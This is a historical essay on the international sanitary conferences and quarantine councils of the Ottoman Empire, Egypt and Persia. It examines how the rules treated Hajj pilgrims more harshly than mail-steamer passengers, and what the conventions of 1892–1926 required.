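At the 1851 conference Bartoletti persuaded the delegates that larger ships should pay more tax. Foreign ships above 50 tons would owe three piastres a ton, and Ottoman ships two. The foreign delegates asked for five months to obtain their governments' consent, but no answer came. The Ottomans offered lower rates in 1862. Britain, whose ships would have paid the most, complained in 1866 that the service had too many officials and paid them too much. The governments finally agreed in 1872 on a scale that rose with tonnage. They also set up a mixed committee to discuss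 any later change, so the Ottoman government still could not raise the tax alone.

On the Persian frontier, the service also charged ten piastres for each Shiite pilgrim travelling to the holy cities of Najaf and Karbala, and fifty for each corpse that a family brought there for burial. Officials taxed a record 7,558 corpses in 1912–13, which would have raised almost 380,000 piastres at the full rate. Frank Clemow, the British delegate on the council, said there was no known case of these bodies spreading plague or cholera. He suspected that local officials were exploiting the mourners.

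The Ottoman government could not spend this income on health reforms in Iraq without the consent of the council's foreign members, so its own treasury had to pay for most of them. The treasury also paid much of the cost in the Hejaz. When the government set up a health administration there in 1910, it contributed about 1.28 million piastres, while foreign pilgrims' fees brought in 130,000 and local taxes 50,000.

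### From a resolution in Paris to the quarantine stations

The conferences had no staff of their own, so they relied on governments and councils to carry out their resolutions. In their 1894 decisions on the pilgrimage, for example, delegates in Paris called for a stronger health service in the Hejaz after the cholera of 1893, including a small sanitary police. The Ottoman delegate, Turhan Bey, reported to his government, and on 3 March 1894 an imperial order put him in charge of building a quarantine station for Indian pilgrims at Sheikh Said, near the southern entrance to the Red Sea. The government also had disinfecting machines installed on pilgrim ships leaving Ottoman ports.

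The council then had to change its own rules, and in April 1895 it extended the quarantine for pilgrim ships from the five days allowed since 1880 to ten. Thirty years earlier it had refused to tighten its rules for shipping in general. A longer wait for pilgrims was probably easier for the European delegates to accept because it did not affect most of their countries' trade.

Carrying out the reforms in the Hejaz was harder. Kasım İzzeddin, a Lebanese doctor in the Ottoman service, brought medical teams to the region, repaired water pipes and built fumigation stations in the port of Jeddah. In May 1895 attackers killed the British vice-consul there and wounded the British, French and Russian consuls. Bulmuş describes the attack as a protest against the health measures. Afterwards the town's sanitary workers neglected their duties.

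### Ottoman uses of quarantine

The Ottomans had their own strong reasons to want quarantine. Cholera repeatedly reached the empire from India and Persia, and quarantine stations also extended the government's authority into distant provinces. By 1896 the quarantine service had 65 stations in Anatolia, 17 on the Persian frontier and 12 around the Red Sea and the Hejaz, with 511 employees in all. Each of the early stations had a Muslim administrator and a European doctor.

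In 1846 Muhammad Ali, the ruler of Egypt, sailed to Constantinople to pay homage to the sultan, whose armies he had defeated in the previous decade. Quarantine officials stopped his ship at Smyrna because it came from a country with plague. He waited eight days for inspectors to arrive from the capital and disinfect the ship.

The Ottoman government could be much less firm with its European allies. During the Crimean War a French marshal refused to quarantine his troops. In April 1855 the Ottomans let between 15,000 and 20,000 French guardsmen camp in Constantinople, where cholera broke out among them and spread to nearby districts.

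At the 1874 conference many delegates wanted to relax or abolish quarantine. The Ottoman delegates, supported by Greece, argued for strict enforcement of the rules drawn up in 1866. The conference let each state choose between quarantine and medical inspection, and according to Bulmuş the states that kept quarantine promised to make it less severe. Ersoy and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that the Ottoman argument prevailed, but the Ottomans did preserve their right to use quarantine. When cholera swept Europe in 1892, they quarantined trains arriving from the west.

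In 1894 the Italian delegates proposed turning the Constantinople council into a mixed body or, failing that, sending a separate international mission to oversee health in the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf. Turhan Bey refused both proposals while his government was carrying out other decisions of the same conference, which suggests that the Ottomans objected less to the health measures than to losing control of them.

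The railway from Damascus to Medina, which opened in 1908, strengthened the Ottomans' bargaining position. Pilgrims could now reach the Hejaz without passing through the controls at Suez, so Britain wanted checks along the line. But the Ottoman government needed foreign consent to pay for a station out of the health taxes. İzzeddin and Clemow worked out a compromise. Staff at the first, makeshift station inspected 12,933 pilgrims in 1908 and found 101 cases of cholera, 57 of them fatal. Clemow thought the site had too little water and was vulnerable to attack. The Ottomans moved the station to Tebouk, as he recommended, but continued to run it themselves.

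The 1911–12 conference accepted that the Ottoman Empire could run its own health service along the railway, but it rejected another of İzzeddin's demands. He had argued that if crowds of Muslim pilgrims needed a special health administration, so did the Christians and Jews who travelled to Jerusalem. His point about equal treatment was fair, though Bulmuş notes that the proposal would also have let the Ottomans detain ships carrying Jewish immigrants from Russia.

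### Alexandria under international control

Egypt's council began in 1831, when Muhammad Ali assigned a commission of European consuls to organise quarantine. He employed most of the Europeans in the health service at that time and could direct their work. His successors had less power over them, and the British occupation of 1882 weakened Egyptian authority further.

The arrangements of 1892, part of a bargain between Britain and its European rivals, cut the number of Egyptian members on the Alexandria council from nine to three, besides the president. Proust welcomed this as the model for Constantinople. According to his account, in Bulmuş's translation, the remaining government appointees could not vote when the council was tied, and a permanent committee replaced the president in urgent decisions.

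The council supervised traffic through the canal as well as the quarantine of pilgrims. *The past and present of pandemic management* (D'Abramo, 2021) reports that captains of infected or suspect ships had to declare their route at the council's station in Suez. Governments represented on the council could then track the ships by telegraph and punish any that left the declared route to approach one of their ports.

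The council also ran the large pilgrim station at al-Tur, on the Gulf of Suez. The Egyptian government paid for its buildings and equipment, and each pilgrim had to pay for the compulsory procedures. The council's president, Armand Ruffer, found the 1892 rules hard to apply when 500 or 1,000 people landed at once. He remarked on how easily "gentlemen sitting comfortably in Venice" ordered the disinfection of thousands.

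Even prominent Egyptians had little recourse. İbrahim Rifat Pasha, a general who helped lead the official pilgrimage procession in 1903, spent 16 days at al-Tur on his way home because one pilgrim was said to have plague. He protested to the Egyptian interior minister about how the staff had treated his party, and was told they had to comply.

The European members pursued their own disputes. *Quarantine at the Eastern gate*, a 2022 study based on Italian archives, describes the council between 1899 and 1905 as a place where national interests competed with public health.

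### Tehran and Tangier

Joseph-Désiré Tholozan, a French doctor, founded Persia's health council in 1868. It was soon in a dispute with the Ottomans over who was infecting whom. In 1871 Bartoletti accused Persia of ignoring cases of plague and called for a guarded line along the frontier. Tholozan blamed nomads on the Ottoman side and said the Ottomans should improve living conditions there instead.

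The Persian government also had disagreements with the council. According to a record in the Qatar Digital Library, apparently of one of the council's meetings, the members refused to move a planned quarantine station from a garden that the government used for receptions. Another site would have cost an extra 20,000 tomans, and the members doubted that the government could pay. They suggested holding the receptions in the new station, since nobody would be giving any during a cholera epidemic.

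Britain ran its own quarantine stations in the Persian Gulf. The 1903 convention had provided for ship inspections at Hormuz, but the Ottomans abandoned their station there under international pressure. Clemow argued that the British stations made special treaty rules for the Gulf unnecessary.

The council at Tangier consisted of foreign consuls. In 1840, the sultan of Morocco had left them in charge of protecting public health along his coast.

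### The end of the councils

The Ottoman government declared the capitulations void in 1914, but the European powers did not accept this until after the war. Turkey secured their abolition in the Treaty of Lausanne, signed on 24 July 1923. Article 114 abolished the Constantinople council and made the Turkish administration responsible for health controls on the country's coasts and frontiers, according to the copy held by the Qatar Digital Library.

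Some outside influence remained. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Declaration relating to sanitary matters* (1923) required Turkey to draw up its quarantine rules with the help of three European advisers and in line with the international conventions. Turkey kept the revenue from its health taxes but had to put it in a special budget and spend it only on its health administration. A commission of the powers that had sat on the council, excluding defeated Germany, Austria and Hungary, was to decide what to do with the council's reserve funds.

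Egypt had to wait another fifteen years. Britain recognised its independence in 1922, but Egypt's delegation to the 1926 conference included Major Charles P. Thomson, the president of the quarantine board, who held a British military decoration. The World and Japan Database (1926) lists him beside Egypt's minister in Paris.

Foreign governments still wanted seats. *The Minister in Egypt (Jardine) to the Secretary of State* (Jardine, 1931) describes the American minister in Cairo's efforts to get one for the United States. He made the request in May, and by August Washington was telling him to find out why Egypt had not answered. In November he raised the matter with the British High Commissioner. The Egyptian foreign minister replied in February 1932, according to a second dispatch (Jardine, 1932).

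An international agreement signed at Montreux in 1937 abolished the capitulations in Egypt, which removed the legal basis for much of the foreign control there. The fourteenth and last sanitary conference met in Paris in 1938, and on 31 October its delegates signed a convention that ended the Alexandria board and transferred its work to the Egyptian government. Ersoy and colleagues mistakenly write that the conference gave Egypt the task of setting up an international council.

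Egypt gained the power to run its quarantine service without a foreign majority directing its officials. But the convention still laid down procedures for ships using Egyptian ports, the Red Sea and Suez, so the Egyptian officials who took over from the board had to apply rules agreed with other governments.

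## How the rules separated pilgrims from mail steamers

The length of quarantine in Egypt depended heavily on who was travelling. In a cholera year around 1900, a pilgrim going home from Mecca through Egypt spent at least fifteen days in a guarded camp. A first-class passenger from Bombay, where cholera was also common, could usually sail through the Suez Canal to Marseille without entering a quarantine station. The pilgrimage had become the conferences' main target after the epidemic of 1865.

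### The outbreak at Mecca in 1865

Cholera broke out in Mecca in May 1865, around the time of the Hajj. Huber puts pilgrim deaths at about 15,000, while Ersoy and colleagues cite 30,000 from Proust, the French delegate. Both numbers are rough, and Proust's deserves less confidence. It comes from his account of a heap of pilgrims' corpses and sacrificed sheep, which he blamed for spreading the epidemic. He was also a leading advocate of European control over Ottoman quarantine.

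Mecca had suffered losses like these before. *Advance of Asiatic Cholera* (1847), a notice in a medical journal, reported more than 15,000 deaths in and around the city within a few days. Egyptians heard a false rumour that cholera had reached Suez. In 1865 it did reach Suez. The City of London's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health* for 1866 dates its arrival in Jeddah to 12 May, in Suez to 22 May and in Alexandria to 2 June.

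A French investigator named Grimaud tried to work out how cholera had entered Marseille. His memoir, printed in translation in *Practice of Medicine and Pathology* (1866), lists four ships that arrived from Alexandria between 11 and 16 June. He counted 562 people on them, although his figures for the separate ships add up to 662. The first ship, the *Stella*, carried 67 Algerian pilgrims, two of whom died at sea and a third on landing. When the others left the fort where they had been staying, a crowd from the neighbourhood helped with their baggage, and Grimaud placed the city's first cases in that neighbourhood.

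Grimaud did not trace the other passengers, who included 320 people on the *Syria*, the ship carrying the English mail. They had scattered across Europe, and he suspected that some had since died. He also found that eight of the nine clerks who handled incoming post in Marseille had fallen ill, while none of the 22 in the outgoing office had. Cholera is unlikely to have travelled on dry letters, but he believed it had. On his own evidence, the mail steamer was as suspect as the pilgrims.

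Pilgrims were easier to follow because they travelled as a group, and also easier to blame. A correspondent's *Letter from Paris* (1865) told medical readers that pilgrims refused on religious grounds to kill the vermin on their bodies. Yet European shipowners were responsible for much of the crowding. *On the Origin of Cholera in Hindostan, and Its Conveyance to Europe* describes 2,000 pilgrims boarding a single steamer at Tangier in one day. British ships alone carried 10,000 pilgrims between Alexandria and other African ports in 1863, and the trade earned good profits at little cost.

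At the 1866 conference, the French delegate Fauvel suggested sending warships to cut off sea traffic from the Hejaz. The delegates recommended ten days' quarantine for ships from infected ports and fifteen for pilgrims if cholera had broken out among them. Muslim delegates protested. Huber points out that many Western delegates who generally disliked quarantine had no objection to fifteen days for pilgrims. British and French officials also feared that the Hajj spread anti-colonial ideas and pan-Islamism, the movement for Muslim political unity.

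### The station at al-Tur

Pilgrims from India and Southeast Asia stopped at Kamaran, an island near the southern end of the Red Sea where the Ottoman government ran a quarantine station. The main checkpoint for Ottoman, North African and southern Russian pilgrims was al-Tur, on the west coast of Sinai, according to The Lausanne Project. The Alexandria health council opened the checkpoint in 1877 with room for up to 6,000 people.

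One of the station's nurses described its routine in *The Hospital. Nursing Section* (1902), a British weekly. Quarantine doctors met each arriving steamer and sent the sick straight to hospital, and boats took everyone else to the landing stage. The pilgrims undressed, and workers put their clothes and goods into numbered sacks and heated them for twenty minutes in disinfecting ovens. They put anything that heat would spoil into a solution of corrosive sublimate, a poisonous mercury compound. Each pilgrim received a long cotton garment and took a shower or bath. Women had their own building, with an Englishwoman in charge. The pilgrims then collected their belongings and dressed, while a doctor looked them over and passport officials took their names.

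Everyone from one ship went on to the same section of the camp, and a small train carried their baggage. Each section was a fenced rectangle 200 metres long and 50 wide, with a hundred tents for six people each. An empty plot of the same size separated it from the next. A doctor visited every pilgrim twice a day. The occupants could speak to outsiders only by telephone or through the fence. Soldiers surrounded each section and guarded a second fence around the whole camp. Bedouin lookouts watched the plain from the hills, and electric lights burned all night.

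When cholera was present, the people in a section could leave only after fifteen days without a case. A new case restarted the count for everyone in the section. Egyptians had to wait eighteen days because they had no long sea voyage ahead during which late cases might appear. Each section had a shop and a restaurant with fixed prices, and the government gave destitute pilgrims two meals a day.

By 1902 the camp had forty sections, but the staff meant to fill only twenty at a time so that they could disinfect the others. That left room for 12,000 people. John Long, a British consul general, boasted that year that the station could process more than 100 pilgrims an hour. At 100 an hour, a ship carrying 1,000 people would have taken ten hours, and a full camp five days without a break. The camp had already been overwhelmed once, in July 1893, when it held over 12,000 pilgrims, five more ships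 were about to arrive, and its director had to ask for help.

Ruffer, the Alexandria council's president, also praised the camp. In *Measures taken at Tor and Suez against ships* (1900), which Huber quotes, he called its measures "fairly satisfactory". His reasons included that the pilgrims were "so to speak, in our power" and that time was "of little object". He probably would not have said the latter about passengers on a liner.

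Ruffer doubted that anyone could determine the right length of detention scientifically. Many pilgrims arrived with diarrhoea from causes other than cholera, and the laboratory could not test the stools of hundreds of people. Others had been trading on their journey and brought large amounts of baggage to disinfect. He concluded that "the only safety" lay in watching the pilgrims after they had returned home.

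British ports already did something similar for other travellers. When the steamer *Sunda* reached the Thames from Calcutta in 1899 with a suspected plague case, health officers took the patient to hospital, disinfected the ship and passed on the names and addresses of everyone else aboard, according to the London County Council's health report for that year.

### What the pilgrims found there

Pilgrims' own accounts describe a much worse place. Huber cites Mohammad Sadiq, an Egyptian traveller who found disorder, damaged tents and a decaying corpse in one of the tents. Others complained about brackish water, poor food and a shortage of tents. Mohammad Hosayn Farahani, a Persian who made the pilgrimage in 1885–86, thought the fees for the compulsory procedures exorbitant and noticed that people could easily get round the rules. Sultan Jahan Begum of Bhopal, a princely state in India, hoped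 that her "friendship with and fidelity to the British Government" would spare her from them altogether. In 1877, the year the station opened, pilgrims revolted against the camp's supervisors and the Egyptian army had to suppress the revolt.

These accounts differ from the official ones partly because they date from different times. D'Abramo notes that Justin Karlinski, a doctor who reported on the station in 1891, counted more than two million germs in each cubic centimetre of its stored drinking water. By 1900 the station had running water, a laboratory and modern disinfecting equipment. The nurse of 1902 admired these arrangements and thought the air at al-Tur healthy, but she also wrote that a sister might care for forty or fifty patients and that a sandstorm had blown down many of the hospital tents.

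Official accounts also left out how long pilgrims were held, which mattered most to them. Long judged the station by how fast pilgrims passed through its baths, but the baths were only the start of a stay of two weeks or more. Foul water may have lengthened that stay. If it gave people diarrhoea, doctors who could not test every patient might have treated some of them as new cholera cases.

### Through the canal without touching land

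Under rules agreed in 1892, other ships could pass through the canal "in quarantine", without waiting at either end, if they avoided all contact with the shore. At the Dresden conference the following year, delegates argued that steamers and trains could cross much of the world sealed off from the places they passed through.

Health officers at Suez first had to decide how dangerous each ship was. They classed a ship as infected if it had had a cholera case within the last seven days (the five-day incubation period plus a two-day margin), suspect if its last case was earlier, and healthy if it had had none. According to Huber, only ships that carried both a doctor and a disinfecting stove could use the scheme.

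If a ship had cholera on board, the officers could send people to Moses' Wells, a small station about six miles from Suez. Ruffer considered it a model of its kind. It held fifty passengers at a time, less than a tenth as many as one full section at al-Tur.

Guards and a pilot then travelled with the ship through the canal, while military patrols on the banks made sure nobody and nothing left it. Afterwards the guards and pilots had to quarantine on a floating station. Shipping companies often discharged stokers and other seamen at Suez. These men went to Moses' Wells for disinfection and then by train to Port Said, and their consul was told by telegram where they were. On leaving the canal, the ship had to telegraph every port on its route, and any of them could refuse to let it land. An Austrian delegate in 1892 called the telegram a "prophylactic measure".

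The system relied on captains to report illness honestly and keep their passengers on board. Many observers expected captains to dodge the checks whenever complying cost money or annoyed important travellers. Pilgrims could also evade the rules, as Farahani found, but they had to do so while soldiers watched them.

Doctors also distinguished between people on the same ship, mostly confining their checks and quarantine to third-class passengers and the crew. First-class passengers expected to travel without interruption. *Progress in Fevers (1903)* reports the observations of R. Freer, a former surgeon with the P&O line, the main British mail company on the eastern routes. At Bombay, officials examined both crew and passengers but disinfected only the belongings of "natives", in a way Freer considered "farcical". He was more worried about rats, which infested passenger ships as much as cargo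 ships and were not confined to the third-class areas.

The delegates gave warships the most freedom, exempting them from the rules even though crews lived in close quarters and navies visited infected ports. At the other extreme, they always treated "gypsies", other itinerant people and migrants crossing borders as suspicious, whatever the conditions where they came from.

### From Bombay in the spring of 1897

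The plague epidemic in Bombay put pilgrims and mail steamer passengers under suspicion in the same season. In January 1897, news came that two pilgrims had died of plague on the *Pekin*, a steamer taking them from Bombay to Jeddah. Some European governments pressed Britain to ban that year's pilgrimage from India. The Bombay government opposed a complete ban, so from 1 February the authorities at first closed only Bombay and Karachi to pilgrim ships. By then several hundred pilgrims had reached Bombay, hoping to sail on the *Pekin* around 8 February.

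The Indian government next drew up a plan to let pilgrims leave from other ports. They would wait in observation camps, have their belongings disinfected and travel to their ships by special train. The plan never took effect. On 20 February the government suspended the whole season's pilgrimage, stating in the order that no lesser measure would satisfy the European governments and Turkey. *The pilgrimage to Mecca*, a chapter of Nathan's official account of the epidemic, reprints this order. Local officials also received instructions to publicize the reason for the suspension, presumably so that Muslims would direct their anger at Europe as well as the Indian government.

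According to Nathan's chapter, the pilgrims stranded in Bombay had to go to a camp at Nasik for ten days, or longer if plague appeared among them. A camp doctor diagnosed plague in one man. The first group left for home on 8 March, a month after they had hoped to sail for Jeddah. The government refunded their steamer tickets and paid their fares home.

Money could not make up for the whole loss. Nathan describes about 150 pilgrims from Central Asia, some of whom had spent their life savings on the journey. Snow had blocked the passes behind them, and they asked to stay in India until the next pilgrimage. The government agreed, and gave 30 rupees each to the poor among them who preferred to go home. Onmanorama (2025), an Indian news site, reports that the pilgrimage could not resume for four years.

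The *Dilwara*, a British troop transport, also sailed from Bombay that spring. Military doctors had to examine its troops and passengers, so the port's civilian health staff inspected only the ship and its crew. One person died of plague after the ship left. At Suez, officials sent the patient's two attendants to Moses' Wells, and the ship went through the canal at once. It reached Southampton on 6 April, where a medical inspector and the local authorities let all 1,235 people on board land. Apart from the two attendants, nobody seems to have been delayed for long. A government spokesman told Parliament that Britain had dealt with the infection without detaining anybody on arrival, and members called out "Hear, hear" (Hansard, 30 April 1897).

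The P&O mail steamers had more trouble, even when everyone aboard was healthy. Ships from Australia took on mail and passengers from Bombay at Aden, and then had to quarantine at Mediterranean ports. In Hansard for 12 April 1897, the MP John Henniker Heaton complained on behalf of the Australian passengers, who faced quarantine at Brindisi and Marseille because of the passengers from Bombay. Nearly all the passengers on one steamer, the *Parramatta*, signed a petition against the practice, according to a question in Hansard for 1 June 1897. They could not go ashore at the ports of call and objected to the delay and discomfort.

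Mail steamers were also subject to quarantine, and their passengers resented it just as pilgrims did. But the steamers kept running. Passengers from Bombay could still travel to Europe during an epidemic that stopped other people from Bombay going to Arabia, and they continued to do so in later years. In February 1899 the *Himalaya* took on passengers and stewards at Aden from the *Egypt*, a steamer that had landed a plague patient at Bombay. The *Himalaya* went through the canal in quarantine without being disinfected and arrived thirteen days later in the Thames, where officers inspected it and took no further action.

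### How far the risks differed

There were good reasons to worry more about the Hajj than about a single liner. About 100,000 pilgrims went to Mecca in 1902, and nearly 40,000 of them came from the north. An Indian pilgrim with cholera might never go near Europe but could infect others who would soon travel to Egypt, Algeria or Russia. Cholera had spread this way in 1865, and it struck the pilgrimage again in 1893, killing 60,000 people according to *Progress in Medicine* (1894). Nobody could watch everyone at Mecca the way a ship's doctor could watch a thousand passengers for three weeks. This is the best medical argument for stopping the pilgrims of 1897 while letting the *Dilwara* sail.

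Crowding is a weaker argument. Pilgrim ships were often dangerously full, but the *Dilwara* was densely packed too, and plague did not spread widely on either the *Dilwara* or the *Pekin*. Where overcrowding did make pilgrims more likely to spread disease, governments could have made shipowners carry fewer of them, which would also have helped protect the pilgrims from infecting one another.

The mail route also carried infection. *The Third Plague Pandemic in Europe* traces the plague conference of 1897 partly to the deaths of two sailors from Bombay on a ship in London the year before. Similar cases continued for years. In 1914 a kitchen hand on the *Caledonia* fell ill four days out of Bombay. The ship landed him at Suez, where tests confirmed plague, and went on to reach the Thames on 13 March, less than three weeks after leaving India, according to the Port of London's health report.

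A higher risk among pilgrims would not by itself mean that they needed a different kind of quarantine. When a disease appeared on a well-equipped steamer, officers removed the patient and close contacts and let everyone else continue, but a case of cholera in a section at al-Tur meant that up to 600 people had to start their fifteen days again. If each of them had only a one in 10,000 chance of falling ill on any given day, a full section would have had only about a 40% chance of getting through fifteen days without a new case.

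Fifteen days was also three times the incubation period of cholera. Ruffer's staff could defend the extra time because some healthy-looking people carry the bacterium for longer, but this was equally true of passengers on liners. The *Dilwara* is an imperfect comparison because its patient had plague, which seldom spreads directly from person to person. But the plague rules of 1897 took their treatment of infected ships from the cholera rules of 1892, so a steamer with cholera on board would probably have been treated similarly.

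Commercial interests explain much of the difference in treatment that medical reasons do not. Delaying a liner cost its owners money and held up the mail, while delaying pilgrims mostly hurt the pilgrims themselves. Some health specialists later admitted that trade had influenced the rules. When a League of Nations commission proposed changes to the 1912 convention, the British periodical column *Notes and Comments (1922)* remarked that commerce had shaped the convention's clauses as much as public health had.

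The camps that India had planned in February 1897 would have treated pilgrims more like other passengers, by checking them before departure and then letting them travel. The authorities used such camps when the pilgrimage resumed. Onmanorama describes one at Beypore, on the Malabar coast, where pilgrims waited ten days so they could board a steamer as soon as they reached Bombay. The British opened it to calm local Muslims' resentment that other pilgrims had spent weeks in quarantine at Bombay and that some had reached Arabia after the feast they had travelled to attend.

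## What the sanitary treaties required and whom they protected

Governments concluded seven main sanitary conventions between 1892 and 1926, which included the rules for al-Tur and the Suez Canal. European states mostly promised each other not to hold ships, travellers or goods longer than the treaties allowed, but for Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and the Persian Gulf, the conventions mostly prescribed checks.

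| Convention | Diseases and places | What governments had to report | Limits on measures | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice 1892 | Cholera; Suez Canal | No general duty | Ships could use the canal in quarantine instead of waiting | Thirteen European parties and the Ottoman Empire |
| Dresden 1893 | Cholera; Europe | Outbreaks | Limits on holding travellers and goods | European states |
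| Paris 1894 | Cholera; Asian ports, the Hajj, the Persian Gulf | No general duty | Few, since it mainly added checks | European states and Persia |
| Venice 1897 | Plague; Europe, the Red Sea, the Persian Gulf | Plague cases | Modelled on the cholera rules | Sixteen European states, the Ottoman Empire and Persia |
| Paris 1903 | Cholera and plague; all the places above | First cases at once, then weekly reports | Five days for cholera, ten for plague | Twenty signatories, including Egypt, Persia, Brazil and the United States |
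| Paris 1912 | Yellow fever added | Also the first case in each new area | Goods exempt from disinfection against yellow fever | Forty governments named delegates |
| Paris 1926 | Typhus and smallpox added | Also epidemics of typhus and smallpox | Five to fourteen days, depending on the disease | 67 entries on the signature list, some for colonies |

The Dresden convention bound European states in their dealings with one another, so it protected German exporters from French port officials as well as France from cholera in Germany. *The Nineteenth Century Colonial Fingerprints on Public Health Diplomacy* (Aginam 2003) describes the convention as an effort to police Europe's boundaries against cholera, which leaves out the protection it gave exporters.

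By contrast, the copy of the 1894 convention held by the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, begins with health policing in departure ports in British India and the Dutch colonies, then turns to the inspection of pilgrims in the Red Sea. The Ottoman Empire ruled Mecca but is not listed among the parties in the UK Parliament's *International Sanitary Convention (1894)*. Apart from Persia, the states that accepted these pilgrimage rules were European.

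Ratification could be slow. Governments deposited their ratifications of the Dresden convention within ten months (Hansard, 15 March 1894), but the 1894 convention took four years. Ratifications of the 1903 convention did not reach Paris until April 1907 (FCDO 1907), and those of the 1912 convention did not arrive until October 1920, after the First World War.

Older treaties also stayed in force for any state that did not join the newer ones. Czechoslovakia acceded to the 1897 plague convention in June 1921, according to the UK Parliament's *International Sanitary Convention (1897)*, although governments had by then revised its rules twice. According to Fidler, the US State Department complained in 1947 that many states were bound only by obsolete conventions or by none.

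### From the first case to the all-clear

The 1903 convention replaced the four earlier ones for the states that joined it. Its text, in the University of Oregon's *International Sanitary Convention on Cholera and the Plague*, opens by requiring each government to report its first recognised cases of plague or cholera "immediately". The government also had to report where and when the disease had appeared, where it had come from, the number of cases and deaths, and what officials were doing about it. For plague, it had to include any unusual deaths among rats or mice. It then had to send updates at least once a week.

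The news went to the foreign diplomats or consuls in the infected country's capital, who passed it on. Governments without a representative there received a telegram. The delegates recognised that a government could report only the cases it knew about, so they urged states to make their doctors declare cases, but did not require it.

The rest of the first part limited what other states could do with the information. If Hamburg reported a single cholera patient, other governments could not act against the city until the disease had formed a "foyer", which the 1912 convention defines as spread beyond the surroundings of the first case or cases. Even then, if Germany was working to contain the outbreak, they could restrict only arrivals from the infected area, which might be one port or one district of a town.

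Ports had to give a ship from Hamburg immediate permission to land if it had no cholera cases on board. Its passengers could go ashore, though health officers at their destinations could check on them until five days after the ship had left Hamburg. If there had been a recent case on board, the port could isolate the other passengers for up to five days. For plague, the maximum was ten days, with no more than five in isolation.

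Goods had even stronger protection. Officials could ban only used clothing, bedding and rags, and could disinfect other cargo only if they considered it infected. Letters, which ports had once disinfected, had to pass untouched. Officials could not hold trains at a frontier, although they could detach an infected carriage. Hamburg would no longer count as infected five days after its last patient had died, recovered or gone into isolation, once disinfection was complete.

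### Why governments wanted a ceiling

Ports could impose less quarantine than these limits allowed, but not more. Before a voyage began, shipowners could therefore work out the longest delay they faced. The limits also weakened the old pressure on ports to copy their strictest neighbour, which had kept Malta from shortening its quarantine in 1838. A common maximum made it harder to justify retaliating against a more lenient port.

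The ceiling on quarantine measures was also meant to make governments more willing to report outbreaks honestly. Without one, every other port could impose whatever quarantine it liked on a country that reported cholera, so governments had good reason to conceal outbreaks. Under the convention, a government that reported cholera could expect a few days of checks on ships from one area. Other governments accepted the same limits because their own ports might be infected the following year.

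Governments still had some incentive to hide an outbreak. If it stayed secret, they avoided restrictions altogether, and the convention fined ships' captains but had no penalty for governments that failed to report. But concealment put a government at a disadvantage if it was discovered. Other states confined their measures to the infected area defined in the notification, and a government that had sent none could not point to any such boundary.

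The limit on restrictions also protected India's exports. Other governments could not ban raw cotton from Bombay when the city had plague, because cotton was not on the list of goods they could ban. British merchants and shipowners took much of the profit from that trade, but Indian growers and traders would also have suffered from a ban.

The United States was less willing to accept a maximum. When the Senate approved the 1912 convention, it reserved the right to take special quarantine measures, according to the US Senate's *International Sanitary Convention* (1913). American and Canadian delegates made similar reservations in 1926. Both countries received many immigrants, so they probably worried more about arrivals than about foreign restrictions on their own ships.

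### Counting the articles of 1903

The legal scholar David Fidler calculated that 131 of the 184 articles in the 1903 convention (71%) dealt with places or events outside Europe. Aginam uses this figure to argue that the treaty's main purpose was to keep foreign diseases out of Europe.

The treaty text supports the count almost exactly. Articles 46 to 161, 116 in all, contain the special rules for countries outside Europe and for pilgrimages. The next fifteen cover the health councils in Alexandria, Constantinople and Tangier, bringing the total to 131. Adding article 180, on the cost of a quarantine station at Hormuz, would make it 132. The figure could arguably be lower, because Constantinople lies mostly on the European side of the Bosphorus. Without the eleven articles on its council, the share falls to 65%.

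The count shows where the delegates wanted most of the detailed work done, but it is weaker evidence of whom that work protected. Three of the 131 articles concern ships from infected ports in Europe and the Mediterranean, which helps protect Egypt and the countries beyond it from European outbreaks. Another 29 regulate pilgrim ships before departure and at sea. Each pilgrim was to have 1.5 square metres of space between decks, five litres of drinking water a day and free medical care. A captain who carried more than 100 pilgrims without a doctor faced a fine of 300 Turkish pounds, and one who failed to supply the promised food or water had to pay the affected pilgrim two pounds. These rules protected the pilgrims as well as helping to keep cholera out of Europe.

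Articles also differ greatly in importance, but the count gives the one that abolished quarantine at land frontiers the same weight as one that divides ten Egyptian guards into two grades. The total partly reflects the fact that the treaty merged the Dresden convention with three others that dealt largely with Suez, the pilgrimage and plague from India. For the 1926 convention, Fidler's method gives about 100 articles out of 172, or 58%.

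### Firm duties abroad and recommendations at home

The wording of the 1903 duties is better evidence for the colonial reading than the number of duties. The delegates only recommended that large ports have a medical service, isolation rooms, a laboratory and clean drinking water. Each government could choose how to disinfect goods and kill rats. The main firm requirement was that each coast have one port able to receive any ship, whatever the health of those on board.

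In Egypt, the treaty even set staffing and pay. Suez had to have at least seven doctors, with ordinary medical officers starting at 8,000 francs a year. Its ten guards had to be retired non-commissioned officers from European or Egyptian forces. The requirements for the Ottoman station on Kamaran island included a railway, ice machines and a cemetery drained to half a metre below the graves. The first was the "complete evacuation of the island by its inhabitants", and no European port town faced anything comparable.

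The rules for travellers also differed. A healthy ship from an infected port could land its passengers immediately at Marseille. In the Persian Gulf, the same ship could not land them until five full days after it had left the infected port. Ships from distant ports would already have spent that long at sea, but those from Karachi might have to wait.

Pilgrims returning north through al-Tur had to land, bathe and have their suspect belongings disinfected even when there was no plague or cholera in Arabia, which could take three days. If either disease had appeared there, everyone stayed for seven days after disinfection, and a new case restarted the count for that section of the camp. The seven-day stay was about half the fifteen days required around 1900, but still longer than the five-day maximum for passengers arriving in Europe on a ship that had cholera on board.

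The rules also differed by passengers' class. Doctors could examine first- and second-class passengers at night before departure, but third-class passengers had to wait for daylight. A ship with only a few pilgrims "of the lowest class" did not count as a pilgrim ship, however many richer pilgrims it carried.

The Ottoman Empire did not sign the 1903 convention, yet the other governments wrote eleven articles about its health council. They allowed the empire four voting members, the number Proust had proposed in 1897, and made the council's majority decisions final. They also required the Ottoman government to pay for new quarantine buildings. Their diplomats in Constantinople were to inform the government of the treaty and ask it to join. A treaty does not legally bind a state that has not accepted it, so these articles amounted to a demand. The United States, by contrast, could join the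 next convention while reserving the right to exceed its limits.

Egypt signed, though it was under British occupation and still formally an Ottoman province. It had to increase its annual contribution to the Alexandria council by up to 4,000 Egyptian pounds, minus the revenue from an extra charge on pilgrims at al-Tur. The council could not put new regulations into effect until the foreign powers represented on it approved them.

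The 1912 convention removed one of these inequalities. The 1903 convention had listed the duty to stop sick people from boarding ships under the heading of countries outside Europe. The FCDO's *International Sanitary Convention* (1921), the official British text of the 1912 treaty, includes a shorter version among the general provisions, so the duty now applied to Marseille and Hamburg as well as Bombay.

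### The diseases the treaties left out

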